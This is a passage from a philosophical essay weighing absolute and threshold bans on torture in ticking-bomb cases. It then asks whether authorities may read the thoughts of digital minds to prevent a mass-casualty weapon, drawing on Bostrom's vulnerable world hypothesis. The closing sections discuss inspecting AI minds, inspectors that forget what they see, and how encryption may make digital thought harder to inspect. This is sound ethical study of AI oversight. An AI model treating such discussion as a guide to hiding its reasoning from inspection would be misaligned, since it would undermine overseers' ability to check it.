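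Another reply is that torture taints whatever it achieves. People might well feel this about a conviction or a military victory. It is harder to believe that a child's life is tainted because a stranger was tortured to save it. If torture saved all of humanity, nearly everyone would be tainted by something they had no part in, and their lives would still seem worth saving.

Waldron also compares absolute prohibitions to the rules of a game. A chess player cannot justify an illegal move by pointing out that it would win. But a player can abandon the game if the building is on fire, so the absolutist has to explain why nobody may set aside the ban on torture when everyone is about to die.

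Fried has a better answer to Bentham, which he takes from Kant. On this view, moral rules limit how people may pursue good ends and are not themselves ends to promote. The duty is to refrain from torturing, not to minimize the total amount of torture. Similarly, a doctor who has promised to keep a patient's secret breaks that promise by revealing it, even if doing so stops two other doctors from revealing their patients' secrets.

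This explains how an absolute ban can make sense even when breaking it would prevent many similar acts, but not why the ban should be absolute. A promise is also a constraint, and most people think a doctor may break one to save a life. Fried then appeals to the sacred, “a value than which none is greater”, and to a painting by Leon Golub of a naked man hanging by his feet between two soldiers. The painting may well convince someone that torture is terrible, but Bentham had already granted that.

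### Gewirth: whose fault would the disaster be?

Mavronicola takes the distinctions between infringing, overriding and violating a right from Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1981 that at least one right is absolute. In his example, described in Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), terrorists credibly threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse.

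His argument depends on what he calls the principle of the intervening action. If one person's choice leads to harm only because a second person, who knows the circumstances, deliberately causes it, then the second person is responsible for the harm and the first is not. Critics blamed Martin Luther King for the violence that followed his marches, and Gewirth answers that the people who attacked the marchers were to blame. In the same way, if Abrams refuses and the city burns, the terrorists have violated the citizens' rights and Abrams has not, so his mother's right does not conflict with theirs. Waldron's lecture also includes a version of this reply.

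Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle by supposing that the terrorists had asked only for Abrams's hat. If he had let them destroy the city to keep the hat, most people would hold him partly responsible. But the principle clears him, because the terrorists' deliberate action intervenes here too. The Pomona College notes point out another odd result, which is that the principle would make Abrams completely responsible for his mother's death if he gave in, despite the threat he was under.

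A defender could restrict the principle to demands that would violate someone's rights. The notes include the question of why that restriction makes sense. The obvious explanation is that Abrams may give away his hat but may not torture his mother. But this assumes an answer to the question the principle was supposed to settle, which is whether he may torture his mother when a city is at stake.

Even if Gewirth's argument works, it does not protect the captive in the ticking-bomb case. The absolute right he defends belongs only to innocent people, and protects them only from being targets of what he calls a "homicidal project". The bomber is not innocent, and his interrogators want him alive. McMahan adds that absolute rights for the innocent are hard to defend when anyone is unsure who is innocent. If killing someone may be permissible when there is a 5% chance that he is innocent, the ban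 on killing innocent people is no longer absolute. If even a small chance rules it out, nobody may ever kill an attacker, because there is always some doubt about whether he is innocent.

### Luban: refusing to consider it

*Unthinking the Ticking Bomb* (Luban 2008) questions whether people should try to solve the ticking-bomb problem at all. Shue had suggested that artificial cases make bad ethics, much as hard cases make bad law. Luban considers four readings of this remark and prefers the one that treats "the unthinkable" as an important moral category. A decent person short of money never thinks of selling her child as an option, so she doesn't weigh the costs and benefits. The ticking bomb makes torture an option by presenting it as a puzzle, and Luban thinks people who get used to the puzzle lose part of what kept them from torturing.

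Mayerfeld also worries that the taboo weakens a little each time someone asks whether torture would be right in some new situation, and that discussing torture in general terms makes it easy to forget what it is like. Wolfendale (2019) examines the connection between debating torture and tolerating it, and asks why people treat its justification as open to debate.

According to McMahan, this advice is least adequate for officials who face a real case. From time to time, officials will hold someone they reasonably and correctly believe to be guilty of a terrorist atrocity, and will have some grounds for thinking that torture might produce information that would save lives. They will want guidance. If they refrain and later learn that the captive could have helped them save thousands of people, being told that they should never have considered whether to torture will not console them.

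Luban could reply that people who find torture unthinkable will behave better over a lifetime, even if they fail in one extraordinary case. This is plausible, and it gives parents and police academies a good reason not to teach torture as an option. But an official who refuses to consider torture while a bomb is ticking is still making a decision that affects what happens. Refusing without hesitation may show that he is a good man, but it doesn't settle whether he decided correctly.

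### When the stake is human extinction

In 1978 Fried accepted an exception for catastrophe, writing that it seemed “fanatical” to insist on the absolute rule when killing an innocent person would save a whole nation. He now says he was wrong, and that torture is an even clearer case than killing of an act that is always wrong. His earlier view was close to threshold deontology, which holds that some acts are forbidden even if they do good, unless the harm they would avert passes a very high threshold. Threshold deontology is also the last of the five replies to Bentham in Waldron's lecture, but it gives up the claim that the ban is absolute.

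Of the four arguments, Waldron's is weakened the most when the threat is extinction. A legal system cannot survive without the people it governs, so anyone who values its humane spirit has a reason to save them, even if doing so damages that spirit. Luban's argument loses some of its force, since a government that exists to protect people from tyranny also fails them if it lets them all die. But his point about the relationship between torturer and victim holds however many lives are at risk. So do Sussman's point that torture makes captives betray themselves and Shue's that it wrongs them by attacking them when they are defenceless.

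If the wrong of torture is fixed, a large enough threat can outweigh it, and Shue and Sussman both leave room for that. An absolute ban needs a further premise, such as Fried's that nothing may be weighed against torture, or Gewirth's that the deaths are someone else's responsibility. Neither premise depends on how many people would die, so neither gets weaker as the threat grows. But Gewirth's applies only if someone intends the harm, so it would give no guidance if a weapon were about to escape from a laboratory by accident and the only person who knew how to contain it refused to talk.

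Fried's premise has no such gap, but it becomes very hard to accept when extinction is at stake. He says himself that without ends to pursue “there would be nothing to constrain”, and extinction would end every human pursuit. He could answer that respecting people does not mean ensuring there are always people to respect. That answer is consistent, but unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already accept the ban.

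The absolutist also has to say exactly which acts are forbidden. McMahan asks why inflicting pain just above the threshold for torture should be impossible to justify when inflicting slightly less can be permissible. Under an absolute ban, a tiny difference in pain could determine whether humanity survived. Sussman and Luban partly answer this by distinguishing torture from other violence by what the torturer does to the victim's will, and not just by how much it hurts, but breaking someone's will is also a matter of degree.

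An exception for extinction could also permit torturing children. Fried asks what interrogators should do if a terrorist can withstand torture but would talk if they tortured his young child. McMahan thinks it would clearly be wrong to torture the child merely because that would be quicker. But he says most people agree that it could be permissible if the stakes were high enough and it offered the best chance of saving a city. Anyone who accepts this to save a city can hardly reject it to save the species, and by the same reasoning would have to accept torturing a great many children.

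Fried also asks how certain the catastrophe has to be. If the exception depends on the expected number of deaths, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts the same as the certain death of eight million, roughly the population of New York City. Someone who would permit torture to save New York would then also have to permit it to stop a threat to humanity that was 99.9% likely to kill no one.

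## Arguments for permitting or excusing torture in an extreme case

Rejecting the absolute ban leaves open who may torture, on what grounds, and whether the law should allow it. Writers who think interrogators may torture the bomber disagree about all three questions. Some want judges to authorise torture in advance, while others think torture can be right but should still be a crime.

### Bentham's hundred victims

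Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote about torture in the late 1770s and again in 1804, but published none of it. In a manuscript dated 27 May 1804, he imagines that criminals are torturing a hundred innocent people in a hidden place, and that the authorities have caught a man who knows where it is but refuses to say. Bentham would inflict "equal or superior torture" on that man. He thinks sparing him would not be humane, since it would abandon a hundred innocent people to torture for the sake of one criminal.

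The authorities in this example need only as strong a suspicion that the hundred exist as they would need to arrest someone for a felony. Bentham had also argued in the 1770s that torture may cause less total suffering than prison, because a torturer can stop as soon as he gets his answer, whereas a jailer who locks a man up until he talks may have to hold him for months. That may be true of a man who knows the answer, but Shue's argument shows that it is not true of an innocent one.

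Bentham saw the main danger, which was that legal torture would suit a tyrant as well as a good government. Without torture, a magistrate depends on witnesses coming forward, so people who hate a law can block it by keeping quiet. A magistrate who can torture needs far less help from them. Bentham thought regulation could deal with this danger. He also thought it hypocritical to object to legal torture when soldiers in Ireland, where a rebellion had broken out in 1798, were already using similar methods outside the law and hardly anyone complained.

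### Dershowitz's torture warrants

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, based a practical proposal on the same observation in his 2002 book *Why Terrorism Works*. Interrogators would need a judge's warrant before torturing anyone, and could use only nonlethal methods. In *Tortured Reasoning*, Dershowitz writes that he opposes torture “as a normative matter” but is sure officials would use it if they faced an imminent nuclear or biological attack. Countries that have signed treaties against torture already practise it in secret, where nobody has to answer for it. He believes requiring a warrant would make torture rarer, milder and shorter.

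Dershowitz supports this with two stories about wiretaps. In the early 1960s, when the attorney general could order a national security wiretap without asking a judge, the Kennedy administration allegedly tapped Martin Luther King's phones. Decades later, officials needed a judge's approval. They did not request a wiretap on Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot who had shown little interest in learning to land, because their lawyers expected a judge to refuse.

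The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff (2006) points out in *Torture* that this is the wrong comparison. The stories suggest that officials tap fewer phones when they need a warrant than when they need no permission. But torture is already illegal, so Dershowitz has to compare warrants with a total ban, and the stories provide no evidence about that.

Dershowitz also cites the legal historian John Langbein, but Langbein's work is better evidence against him. Torture was common on the Continent, where courts could order it, while English courts had no such power. In the 81 known English cases, the authorities seem to have relied on the Crown's immunity from legal challenge. The comparison is imperfect because Continental courts often needed a confession to convict someone of a serious crime and English juries did not. Still, approval by judges did not make torture rare. Langbein also warns that legalizing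 torture could create a group with an interest in continuing it.

William Schulz, then head of Amnesty International USA, asked Dershowitz whether he would also favour warrants for police brutality and prisoner rape. Dershowitz asked in return whether Schulz preferred the present situation, in which both are rampant and “we close our eyes”. But as Steinhoff says, Amnesty does not close its eyes, and torture can be exposed instead of licensed. Dershowitz admits that he cannot prove warrants would reduce violence against suspects. This is a weak basis for legalising torture, particularly since an officer who was refused a warrant could torture anyway and say that the judge had not understood the urgency.

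### Torture as self-defence

Steinhoff opposes torture warrants, but he thinks torture is easier to justify than most philosophers admit. He argues that if the police may kill a man to stop him from murdering someone, they may also torture him when nothing else will save his victim. To show that killing is the greater harm, Steinhoff imagines a dictator who orders a prisoner either to kill one of ten innocent people or to torture one of them for two hours. If the prisoner refuses to choose, the dictator will kill all ten. The ten would surely want the prisoner to choose torture.

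The obvious difference is that a captive is no longer attacking anyone. Steinhoff answers with a principle from the philosopher Phillip Montague. If harm is bound to fall on somebody in a group, and some of them are to blame for this while others are not, then someone who can decide who suffers it may direct it at the guilty. In Montague's example, a doctor who wants a heart patient dead swallows the patient's pacemaker. A hasty operation would recover it in time but would kill the doctor. Montague thinks it is right to operate, although the doctor, like the bomber, has already done what makes him guilty.

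One potential victim is enough for the argument, because it depends on guilt and not on large numbers. Steinhoff uses the film *Dirty Harry*, in which a kidnapper has left a girl to suffocate and a detective stands on the kidnapper's wounded leg to find out where she is. Steinhoff thinks the detective was right, and writes that the girl survives. But the police in the film find her dead, as the Frankfurt police found Jakob von Metzler. The error doesn't damage the argument, which needs only a possible case, but it means the film isn't an example of torture working.

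McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* distinguishes this justification from Bentham's. He imagines a captured terrorist whose subordinates are torturing one innocent person on his orders. Interrogators can find the victim only by torturing the terrorist even more severely. McMahan thinks they may do so, although this causes more suffering than it prevents. The terrorist has made himself *liable* to torture because he is the reason somebody must suffer. In McMahan's view, the thousands of lives at stake in the usual ticking-bomb case mislead people into thinking that the number of lives saved justifies the torture.

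The philosopher Warren Quinn drew a distinction that supports the best objection to this. Someone who shoots an attacker is only removing a threat, and would have been just as safe if the attacker had never turned up. An interrogator needs the captive, and uses him to find the bomb. Quinn thought that harming people by using them is generally harder to justify than harming them to remove a threat. McMahan finds this plausible, but asks what would happen if nobody could ever become liable to such use. The police could hurt a bomber to stop him from planting his bomb, but could not hurt him to find it once he had hidden it, so he could protect himself by hiding it quickly.

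David Sussman objects that torture makes the captive collude against himself. Steinhoff replies that armed robbery does this too, because the victim hands over his money out of fear that the robber has created. A police officer who gets a gunman to drop his weapon by threatening to shoot does the same, and hardly anyone thinks the officer wrongs the gunman. So using fear to make someone act against himself is not always wrong, though torture goes much further than the officer's threat.

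The self-defence argument cannot justify torturing the bomber's child, because it depends on the guilt of the person tortured. It therefore matters whether the torturers could be mistaken about a captive's guilt. Steinhoff says that such doubts are not special to torture, since bodyguards may shoot a man who points a gun at a head of state even though the gun might be a toy. He also imagines a gun that causes an attacker unbearable pain with every shot but has only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping him in time, and argues that the victim may still fire it. Because that victim can see who is attacking him, the example suggests only that torture need not be reliable when the captive is guilty. It does not address the case of a captive who may be innocent.

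McMahan separates these doubts more carefully. Torturing a man who turns out to have no connection with terrorism is a far greater wrong than torturing a known terrorist who turns out to have no bomb. Steinhoff, however, suggests that a member of a terrorist group might be liable to torture even if he does not know where the bomb is. Torturing him would save no one, and on McMahan's account a person cannot be liable to harm that does no good.

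### Allhoff's test for moral theories

Philosophers usually start with a moral theory and ask what it implies about the ticking bomb. Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, starts with the ticking bomb and asks which theories survive it. He argues that utilitarianism, virtue ethics, social contract theory and many theories of rights can all permit torture in the pure case, and that the main exception is Kant's moral philosophy. His argument against Kant is short:

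1. If Kant's theory is true, torture is wrong even in the pure case.
2. Torture is not wrong in the pure case.
3. Kant's theory is therefore false.

Allhoff is not troubled that the pure case may never happen, and he draws no conclusion from it about real prisoners such as those at Guantánamo. He points out that critics of utilitarianism rely on equally contrived cases, such as the surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy patient for his organs.

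The difficulty is that absolutists deny the second premise. Allhoff says he can only throw up his hands in exasperation at anyone who rejects it, and he suspects that some of them are disingenuous. That seems unfair to Charles Fried, who accepted an exception for catastrophe in 1978 and gave reasons in *Heaven* for abandoning it.

Allhoff's better reply is that when a theory conflicts with a judgment about a case, people should give up whichever they are less sure of. He is more confident that torture is permissible when billions of lives are at stake and the torture is comparatively minor than he is of any moral theory. Many people would agree. But someone who is just as confident that torture is always wrong can use the same method to reject Allhoff's judgment, so the argument persuades only people who already share that judgment.

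Even people who support a very strong rule against torture can keep that rule and accept that torture may be permitted or excused in an extreme case, as long as the rule allows exceptions in the worst emergencies.

### Threshold deontology and the thousandth victim

The legal philosopher Michael Moore defended a rule of this kind in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article about an Israeli commission's report on the interrogation of terrorist suspects. As Alexander (2000) describes Moore's position in *Deontology at the Threshold*, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, even though there would then be fewer victims. But if enough people are at risk, torture becomes permissible and perhaps obligatory.

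Others have been drawn to the same position. Allhoff notes that even Robert Nozick, who treated rights as limits on what anyone may do for the general good, hesitated in a footnote over whether those limits hold in “cases of catastrophic moral horror”. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture*, Steinhoff calls himself a threshold deontologist.

The threshold matters most when the person who would suffer is innocent, because McMahan thinks liability is enough to justify harming the guilty. He also considers a case in which preventing a disaster requires inflicting 100 units of suffering on someone who is slightly to blame, and whose small share of responsibility makes him liable to only 80. The much greater harm of the disaster would have to justify the other 20.

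To question where the threshold should be, Julian Sanchez (2006) asks someone who would torture to save a million people whether 900,000 would be enough, or 100,000, or 100. Alexander thinks any threshold is arbitrary, and he raises a puzzle that makes the problem look even worse.

Suppose torture becomes permissible once 1,000 lives are at stake. A bomb is about to destroy a building with 999 people inside, and the only person who can tell the police how to disarm it is an innocent witness who is too frightened to talk. Under this rule, the police may not torture her until a courier arrives with a parcel and becomes the 1,000th person in the building.

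Saving the courier cannot justify torturing the witness, since one life is far below the threshold. Saving the other 999 did not justify it a minute earlier, and nothing about them or the witness has changed. Yet by walking in, the courier has made it permissible to torture the witness for the sake of the other 999. Those 999 now have a reason to lock him in, and a firefighter who led one person to safety would make it wrong to do the only thing that could save everyone else.

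In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) takes Alexander's worry to be that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples, and says that whether he is right depends on a more basic question about deontology. One possible answer is that the duty not to torture has great but finite weight. All 999 lives then counted as reasons to torture the witness from the start, and adding the courier's life is enough to outweigh the duty. The threshold may also be vague. Some cases could clearly pass it even if nobody can say exactly where it lies, just as some piles of sand are clearly heaps though nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap.

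This is a good reply to the charge that one extra life cannot matter, but it requires the threshold deontologist to add up harms to different people. That rules out a popular explanation of why nobody may sacrifice one person for several, which is that such harms do not add up because no single person suffers the total. Giving up this explanation may not matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that if harms never add up, there is no reason to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

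Even if lives do add up, the view differs in practice from consequentialism, though it may seem to be just consequentialism with an extra penalty for torture. As McMahan explains, a consequentialist could torture one innocent person for 100 minutes to spare another 101 minutes of the same treatment. Someone who believes in a constraint against torture would require a much bigger difference.

The firefighter case is harder to explain away, because any numerical limit will produce cases like it. Absolutists have the same problem drawing a line between torture and lesser pain. Interviewed in Transcend's *Can Torture Ever Be Moral?*, McMahan denies that they can avoid this problem by admitting grey areas and condemning only the clear cases.

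A threshold deontologist also has to decide how many people may be tortured when torturing one would not be enough to prevent the catastrophe. If the rule is 1,000 lives saved for every person tortured, saving eight billion people would justify torturing eight million innocent ones. The required ratio could rise with the number of victims, but then the deontologist has to defend a series of ratios.

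### Keeping the ban and judging the torturer afterwards

Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on “dirty hands” describes a politician who orders the torture of a rebel leader to save people who might otherwise die in explosions. The politician does this even though he believes that torture is wrong “not just sometimes, but always”. Walzer thinks that political leaders sometimes have to do wrong in this way, and that a good one will feel guilty about it.

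This sounds contradictory, because if the politician was right to give the order, it is not obvious what he is guilty of. Walzer's defenders can answer that the best available choice may still wrong somebody. McMahan reports a different criticism from Christopher Finlay, who thinks Walzer has the conflict backwards because people naturally sympathise with the bomb's potential victims, so ordinary moral feeling requires torture and political principle forbids it. The Frankfurt kidnapping fits Finlay's account rather well, since concern for a child led Wolfgang Daschner to order what Germany's constitution prohibits.

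In *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, Gross (2004) proposes keeping the ban absolute and, if an official breaks it in a catastrophe, letting the public decide afterward how to respond. Torture that was morally justified could earn the official a pardon or even praise, according to *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004), a summary on a law professor's blog. Gross thinks this is better than asking a judge for approval beforehand. Steinhoff gives a good reason to agree, because an interrogator who might face charges will think twice, whereas one with a warrant knows that the state supports him.

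If officials come to expect a pardon, however, the ban will no longer deter them. The Grand Chamber had a similar worry about Daschner's suspended fine. Gross can reply that nobody can count on a pardon. But a frightened public may forgive almost anything officials do to a member of an unpopular minority, so his procedure is likely to give suspects the least protection when they most need it. The public will also judge officials knowing how things turned out, so it may praise one and condemn another who acted on the same evidence but was unlucky.

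McMahan thinks torture can be morally permissible and occasionally even required, but that the law should forbid it unless the person being tortured freely consents. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, arranged for professionals to waterboard him. Governments have tortured people throughout history, nearly always innocent people and for unjust ends, and it is hard to find a real case in which torturing a known wrongdoer prevented a grave wrong. McMahan therefore considers deterring the common kind of torture far more important than protecting the rare interrogator who acts rightly.

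One could object that it is unfair to punish someone for doing the right thing. McMahan agrees that this is a real drawback, but thinks it is worth accepting. He is inclined to rule out even a necessity defence, because it would give people who torture wrongly hope of escaping punishment, and he suggests that a justified torturer should perhaps expect no more than an excuse or a lenient sentence. Allhoff, in *Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity*, prefers to keep the necessity defence, which Israel has tried. Steinhoff would consider excusing the torturer without declaring the torture lawful, and German criminal law already distinguishes between excused and lawful acts in other emergencies.

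People who hold this kind of view can agree that the threat in *Gäfgen v Germany* was illegal and that the court was right to convict the officers. But they would reject the courts' reasoning that nothing, not even a child's life, can be weighed against the ban. On McMahan's view, a guilty kidnapper can make himself liable to such treatment, so Daschner might have done nothing morally wrong if Jakob had been alive and every other method had failed. The court should still have convicted him, because if police were allowed to threaten torture whenever they felt sure, they would threaten many innocent people. The lenient sentences would then be reasonable for an officer who had acted rightly.

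This defence of the ban is easier to accept than an absolutist one because it doesn't require believing that torture would be wrong even if it saved a city. But it depends on how governments behave, so a government that could reliably confine torture to genuine emergencies could rebut it, though the historical record makes such a government hard to imagine.

### What these views imply for the inspection case

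Bentham would almost certainly read the digital mind. Reading need not hurt, so there is little suffering to weigh against the lives at stake, and he would not insist on certainty. But his fear about magistrates applies even more strongly to mind reading, because an authority that could read minds would hardly need witnesses. Dershowitz's warrants suit mind reading better than torture, since reading a mind is more like tapping a phone, which judges already authorise. Allhoff would presumably say that if forbidding torture in the pure case makes a theory implausible, forbidding a painless reading makes it even more implausible.

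Steinhoff and McMahan would ask whether the mind is morally responsible for the threat. If it is knowingly designing a weapon to kill most people, it has little ground to complain about being read. But an AI might be solving a chemistry problem for someone who has hidden the problem's purpose, and then it would not be responsible. An authority that read its mind would need to argue that doing so was much the lesser evil, as it would with any innocent person.

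Extinction is the easy case for a threshold deontologist. Alexander's puzzle about the courier does not arise, because everyone is already at risk and no one can be added to push the number past the threshold. The case is harder when the authority only suspects that there is a weapon, because it must decide whether a small chance of extinction is enough to cross the threshold.

McMahan's argument for a legal ban on torture would also apply to mind reading if authorities were likely to use it mostly on innocent people, as they have used torture. Gross could also keep a ban and let the public judge any official who broke it, but only if the public found out. Daschner recorded his threat in the police file, and Gäfgen knew what the detective had said to him. Mind reading could be harder to discover, because a digital mind might never learn that someone had copied its memory.

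## The case for reading minds to prevent a catastrophe

The ticking-bomb argument assumes a suspect is already in custody, but the best argument for reading minds starts earlier, when anyone could be the bomber. Much of it comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered what a society would have to do if weapons of mass destruction became easy to make. He was thinking about watching people's actions, not their thoughts. The case for reading minds extends his reasoning to minds that could do most of their dangerous work just by thinking.

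### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

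Szilard could hardly have kept this secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the expelled students would have guessed why. Nobody could have confiscated all the glass and batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, rival factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

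Bostrom worries that some future invention will be like this, perhaps in biology. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the “semi-anarchic default condition”. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than the extinction threatened in the inspection case, so someone could accept the hypothesis and still doubt that any invention will let one person kill everybody.

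Bostrom most fears the few people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them, whether out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, or over eight thousand in a world of eight billion. That figure is a guess, but the argument would still hold if it were a hundred times too high, since eighty people could destroy eighty cities, and one person with a sufficiently deadly virus would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

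### Why Bostrom turns to surveillance

Threats of punishment will not stop people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, but calculates that this would help little. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a future weapon, and he treats each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) as about equally likely. Suppose the number is between one and a thousand, and a thousand people are willing to attack. Talking half of them out of it would prevent disaster only if it took more than 500 attackers. Under his assumption, the chance of that is about 10%, so the risk would fall by about that much. If the upper limit and the number of willing people were both a million, the risk would fall by about 5%.

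The remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a state could use such a system.

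Bostrom thinks monitoring everyone on Earth may soon be affordable. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he writes, it would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1% of GDP adjusted for local prices but slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. The difference hardly matters, because a society that had already lost a city would pay much more. He adds that the system could save money overall by reducing ordinary crime.

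Surveillance may also be the gentler option. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Making those hundred people wear tags would be much less cruel than imprisoning them.

Bostrom argues that society may not be able to wait until a particular threat appears before building the system. A blogger might explain tomorrow how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, and the authorities might then have only hours or days to respond, while building the system would take years. He considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that this would be “turnkey totalitarianism”. To reduce the danger, several independent groups might have to give permission before anyone could use it, and each official could see only the information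 needed for a particular decision.

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He grants that total surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid and conventional, and he leaves open whether the added safety would be worth it. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories. Another is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine.

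### Nielsen's doubts

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), takes the hypothesis seriously. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants would not know of fire and would have no reason to fear it until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. Then one of them could burn everything by making a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet, but the example illustrates how a civilization could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

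He contrasts this with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such inventions are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. Nobody can test in the usual way which kind of world we live in. Inventing a cheap weapon that destroyed civilization would refute the friendly hypothesis, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable, and few people would survive to learn from it. Nielsen observes that people's opinions on this depend heavily on their training. A physicist who has studied chain reactions expects to find dangerous surprises in nature, while an economist may not.

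This uncertainty matters because the Panopticon would certainly do harm. Nielsen writes that it is "not at all clear any benefit is worth the cost", and he suspects that there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is the most promising. But he does not want to dismiss surveillance by reflex. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and leaves people at least as free as they are now.

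Nielsen finds it encouraging that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of the people it watched, yet seems to have done far less harm. But as he says, Apple does not have the power of life and death over him, so this is weak evidence about what a state would do with the same information. He argues more convincingly that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, so their record does not show how well a carefully designed one would work.

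### Governing what happens inside a computer

A freedom tag records what people do with their hands and what is on their screens, but it would reveal nothing about a mind that runs as software. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Carl Shulman consider how humans might share a society with such minds. They offer their propositions “very tentatively”. Many are meant to protect digital minds. One is that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent.

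Bostrom and Shulman think that freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, just as campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because freedom of speech is a qualified right and campaign finance laws restrict spending, which is an outward act. Lawyers usually treat the *forum internum* as absolute because it involves no outward act.

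A better reason for treating digital thought differently is that it could have victims. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a sufficiently capable AI could create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". The usual assumption that a thought hurts nobody until someone acts on it would be false for beings that exist only in another mind's thoughts. Regulators might therefore have to monitor and restrict harms that happen entirely within an AI's private thoughts.

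The paper also argues that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Otherwise an owner could secretly copy, imprison or kill a digital mind, so the paper suggests something like the services that protect children from abuse. Inspection would then protect humans as well as digital minds, and a rule against ever looking inside could leave some of those minds helpless.

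An inspection need not reveal much. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to a private computer, report only whether a crime was happening there, and then discard its memories of everything else, which a human police officer cannot promise to do. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked.

Forgetting would also help when the inspector was looking for weapons, because an inspector that remembered a design it found would be one more mind that knew how to make the weapon. Forgetting might not remove the wrong of reading a mind, since the inspector would still have read everything. Bostrom and Shulman add that some things could become easier to hide in a digital world, because cryptography would be more widespread.

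### When thinking is most of the work

Criminal law generally does not punish a man who only imagines a murder, partly because he still has to commit it. He needs a weapon and an opportunity, he may change his mind, and the police may notice his preparations. Likewise, someone who dreams of starting a plague has to find a laboratory and learn to use it, and will probably fail several times.

A digital mind might have much less left to do after it finished thinking. It could work out a design, test parts of it in simulation and remember every detail, then send the result to an accomplice in seconds. It might also think very fast. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed of its computation, so one running a thousand times faster than a human brain could do five years of thinking in under two days. One of Bostrom's examples in the earlier paper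 is a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that could kill billions. A digital mind could not speed up the laboratory work, but at that speed it might do the rest of those five years of labour in less than two days.

The argument for the inspection case can then be put as follows:

1. Technology may at some point allow a single mind, or a small group, to kill most people.
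2. If enough minds have this ability, some will use it, and the threat of punishment will not stop them all.
3. An authority therefore has to stop them before they attack, which means detecting their preparations.
4. For a digital mind, thinking through the design may be most of the preparation, so waiting for an outward act may be too late.
5. The authority must therefore be able to read the thoughts of digital minds that could design such a weapon.
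6. It can do this painlessly, with an inspector that reports only whether a mind is designing a weapon and forgets the rest.
7. Being read in this way is a much smaller harm than the death of most people.
8. The authority may therefore read a digital mind that it suspects of designing such a weapon, even without the mind's consent.

The fourth step separates this argument from older debates about surveillance and torture. The man in the ticking-bomb case has already planted his bomb, but in the inspection case the thinking is part of the attack. Reading the mind is therefore closer to watching someone assemble a bomb than to questioning him afterwards, which makes it easier to defend than torture, even leaving pain aside. Henry Shue's objection that a captive has stopped fighting would not apply to a mind still working on the weapon.

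Whether the fourth step holds depends on the weapon. Szilard could not build a bomb from his real discovery alone, because the fissile material was much harder to get than the idea. Inspectors can therefore work to prevent nuclear attacks by monitoring uranium. The same may be true of biological weapons if an attacker has to order DNA from a few companies that check what they sell. The step is most likely to hold where the ingredients are easy to get, as in Bostrom's story about glass and batteries, or where the weapon is software. Each external bottleneck that a society can guard is a reason not to read minds, and guarding one is usually easier than inspecting every computer.

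Thinking about a weapon is also different from intending to use it. A mind developing a vaccine would have to think hard about how a virus kills, so the inspector would need to recognise the purpose of the work as well as its subject. Whether anyone should rely on the inspector depends heavily on how often it would misjudge that purpose.

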